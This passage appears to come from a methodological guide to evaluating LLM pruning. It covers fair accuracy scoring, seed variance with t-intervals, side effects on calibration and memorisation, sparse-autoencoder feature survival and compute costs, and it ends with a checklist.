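Wagner and colleagues report a clearer case. Before repair, Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity of 38.34 and an accuracy of 58.55% when pruned by magnitude. Pruning it with Wanda gave a similar perplexity of 37.52 but an accuracy of 66.41%. Repairing the Wanda-pruned Qwen2.5-14B cut perplexity from 242.79 to 12.85 but raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

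Accuracy comparisons can also be unfair, because there is more than one way to score multiple-choice questions. A program can compare the raw probabilities of the answers or adjust them for length first. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) uses whichever figure is higher for each task in its main results, so two methods might be scored differently on the same task. The paper therefore recomputes its results with one measure fixed per task, and it is better to do this from the start.

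### How many seeds

Mishra's accuracy gaps varied widely between seeds. For the distilled 1.5B model, the standard deviation was 10.4 points over five seeds, around an average gap of 27.6. For the ordinary 7B model, it was 20.5 points over three seeds, around an average gap that was also 20.5. Dividing by the square root of the number of seeds gives the standard error of each average:

10.4/√5 ≈ 4.7 and 20.5/√3 ≈ 11.8.

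The first gap is 5.9 standard errors from zero and the second only 1.7. The usual threshold of about two standard errors is too lenient here, because a few seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread. With the t-distribution, which accounts for this, a 95% interval excludes zero only if the gap exceeds 2.8 standard errors with five seeds or 4.3 with three.

The true standard errors are probably larger. For the distilled 7B model, Mishra lists the three gaps (−7.2, 22.8 and −18.8) and a standard deviation of 17.5, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. The usual sample estimate divides by two, which gives 21.5. If the other figures use the same formula, the standard errors above become 5.2 and 14.5. The 1.5B result easily holds after this correction, but the 20-point gap at 7B is not established. With the same average and spread, it would take nine seeds for the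 interval to exclude zero.

Most of the uncertainty comes from which calibration samples are drawn, so an engineer should use extra compute to repeat the comparison on new draws, using the same samples for every importance score. Adding test problems would not help much, because with 500 problems and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error from the choice of problems is only 2.2 points.

### What a single benchmark misses

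A pruned model can keep most of its target capability but lose much of its performance elsewhere. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B pruned with different calibration texts. With GSM8K problems as the calibration text, the model kept 85% of its original performance on maths, but only 62% on code and 28% on commonsense questions. Those losses may be acceptable for a maths tool, but testing only on maths would miss them.

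Some side effects do not show up in accuracy. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, in order of cosine similarity, from five models with 4 to 8 billion weights each. They measured two further properties on eight datasets.

The first was confidence calibration, which is unrelated to the calibration set. When a well-calibrated model assigns 90% probability to its answers, 90% of them are right. If only 70% are right, the error is 0.2. The second was the faithfulness of explanations. Standard tools mark the input words that supposedly determined an answer. If deleting those words lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, the explanation is probably faithful. If confidence stays at 0.9, the model was relying on something else.

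The pruned models often kept their accuracy while both properties got worse, and changes in these properties did not follow changes in accuracy. Someone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers a person should check could be misled by a model that passed its accuracy test. Tropeano and colleagues used only one importance score, so their results do not show whether another would protect these properties better.

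Pruning can also have a useful side effect. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing heads that were not needed for a benchmark reduced how often models reproduced their training text word for word. The reduction grew as more heads were removed, whichever benchmark was used to choose them.

### Features that survive pruning

Mechanistic interpretability studies a model's internal features, so the number of features preserved seems a natural way to judge a pruning rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied this measure to three models of one to two billion weights. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the original and pruned models and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match in the pruned model.

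More features survived with Wanda than with magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, 66.9% survived with Wanda and 52.1% with magnitude pruning. Yet Wanda damaged the same model more, raising its perplexity from 64 to 822, while magnitude pruning raised it to 333.

Borobia and colleagues then compared the 100 features that best survived pruning with the 100 that survived least well. They deleted each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. In the unpruned Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the best survivors and 0.696 for the others. Across all three models, before and after pruning, the two groups' averages never differed by more than 1.2%, so the best survivors were no more causally important than the others.

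The test may be too insensitive to show that the groups matter equally. To delete a feature, the program replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which misses about 37% of their variance in Gemma 3. That error is present whichever feature the program deletes. The autoencoder also uses only 64 of its 9,216 features on each token, so deleting one often changes nothing. Most of the measured divergence could therefore come from the reconstruction. Subtracting the divergence of a reconstruction with no feature deleted would show how much the deletion itself adds.

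A count of surviving features is weak evidence that a capability survived pruning. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random seeds had at most 3.9% of their features in common. If the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same seed, that may partly explain why the survival rates after pruning are much higher. Rarely active features get less training, so they would stay closest to their starting point. This could explain why 76.0% of the rarest features in Gemma 3 survived magnitude pruning at 30% sparsity, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent.

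### Counting the cost

An importance score that is slow to compute should be compared with other methods that use the same amount of compute. Wagner and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-7B to the 2:4 pattern with Wanda in 3 minutes, which gave an accuracy of 59.64%. Local reconstruction took another 1.5 hours and raised it to 64.16%. Fine-tuning the whole model through small added matrices took 196 hours and reached 64.02%. A causal score that takes 1.5 hours should therefore have to beat Wanda followed by reconstruction, not Wanda alone. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* makes scoring more efficient by replacing full gradients with those of small added matrices, which halves the memory and cuts the arithmetic by over 96% with similar results.

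Equally sparse models can run at different speeds, since scattered zeros often save no time on ordinary hardware. Mishra reports no timings for head pruning. Reported speedups should also be compared with the share of weights removed. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* reports 22% more tokens per second from removing 20% of GPT-2's heads. Those heads hold less than 7% of the weights in the model's blocks, so the speedup may not apply to the whole model.

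### A checklist

1. Compare the scores at the same budget and with the same units, at the planned sparsity and at one or two others.
2. Use the same calibration draws and weight updates for every score, and tune each one equally.
3. Rerun magnitude and Wanda in the same code.
4. Compare with at least 19 random sets that match the chosen set in layer and weight size.
5. If the score also sets the layer budgets, shuffle the mask within layers.
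6. Measure accuracy on the model's own output, with the metric fixed in advance, and report perplexity beside it.
7. Use at least five calibration draws, and give the gap with its t-interval.
8. Test other abilities the model must keep, and its confidence if anyone will rely on it.
9. Report scoring time, repair time, memory and measured speed on the target hardware.
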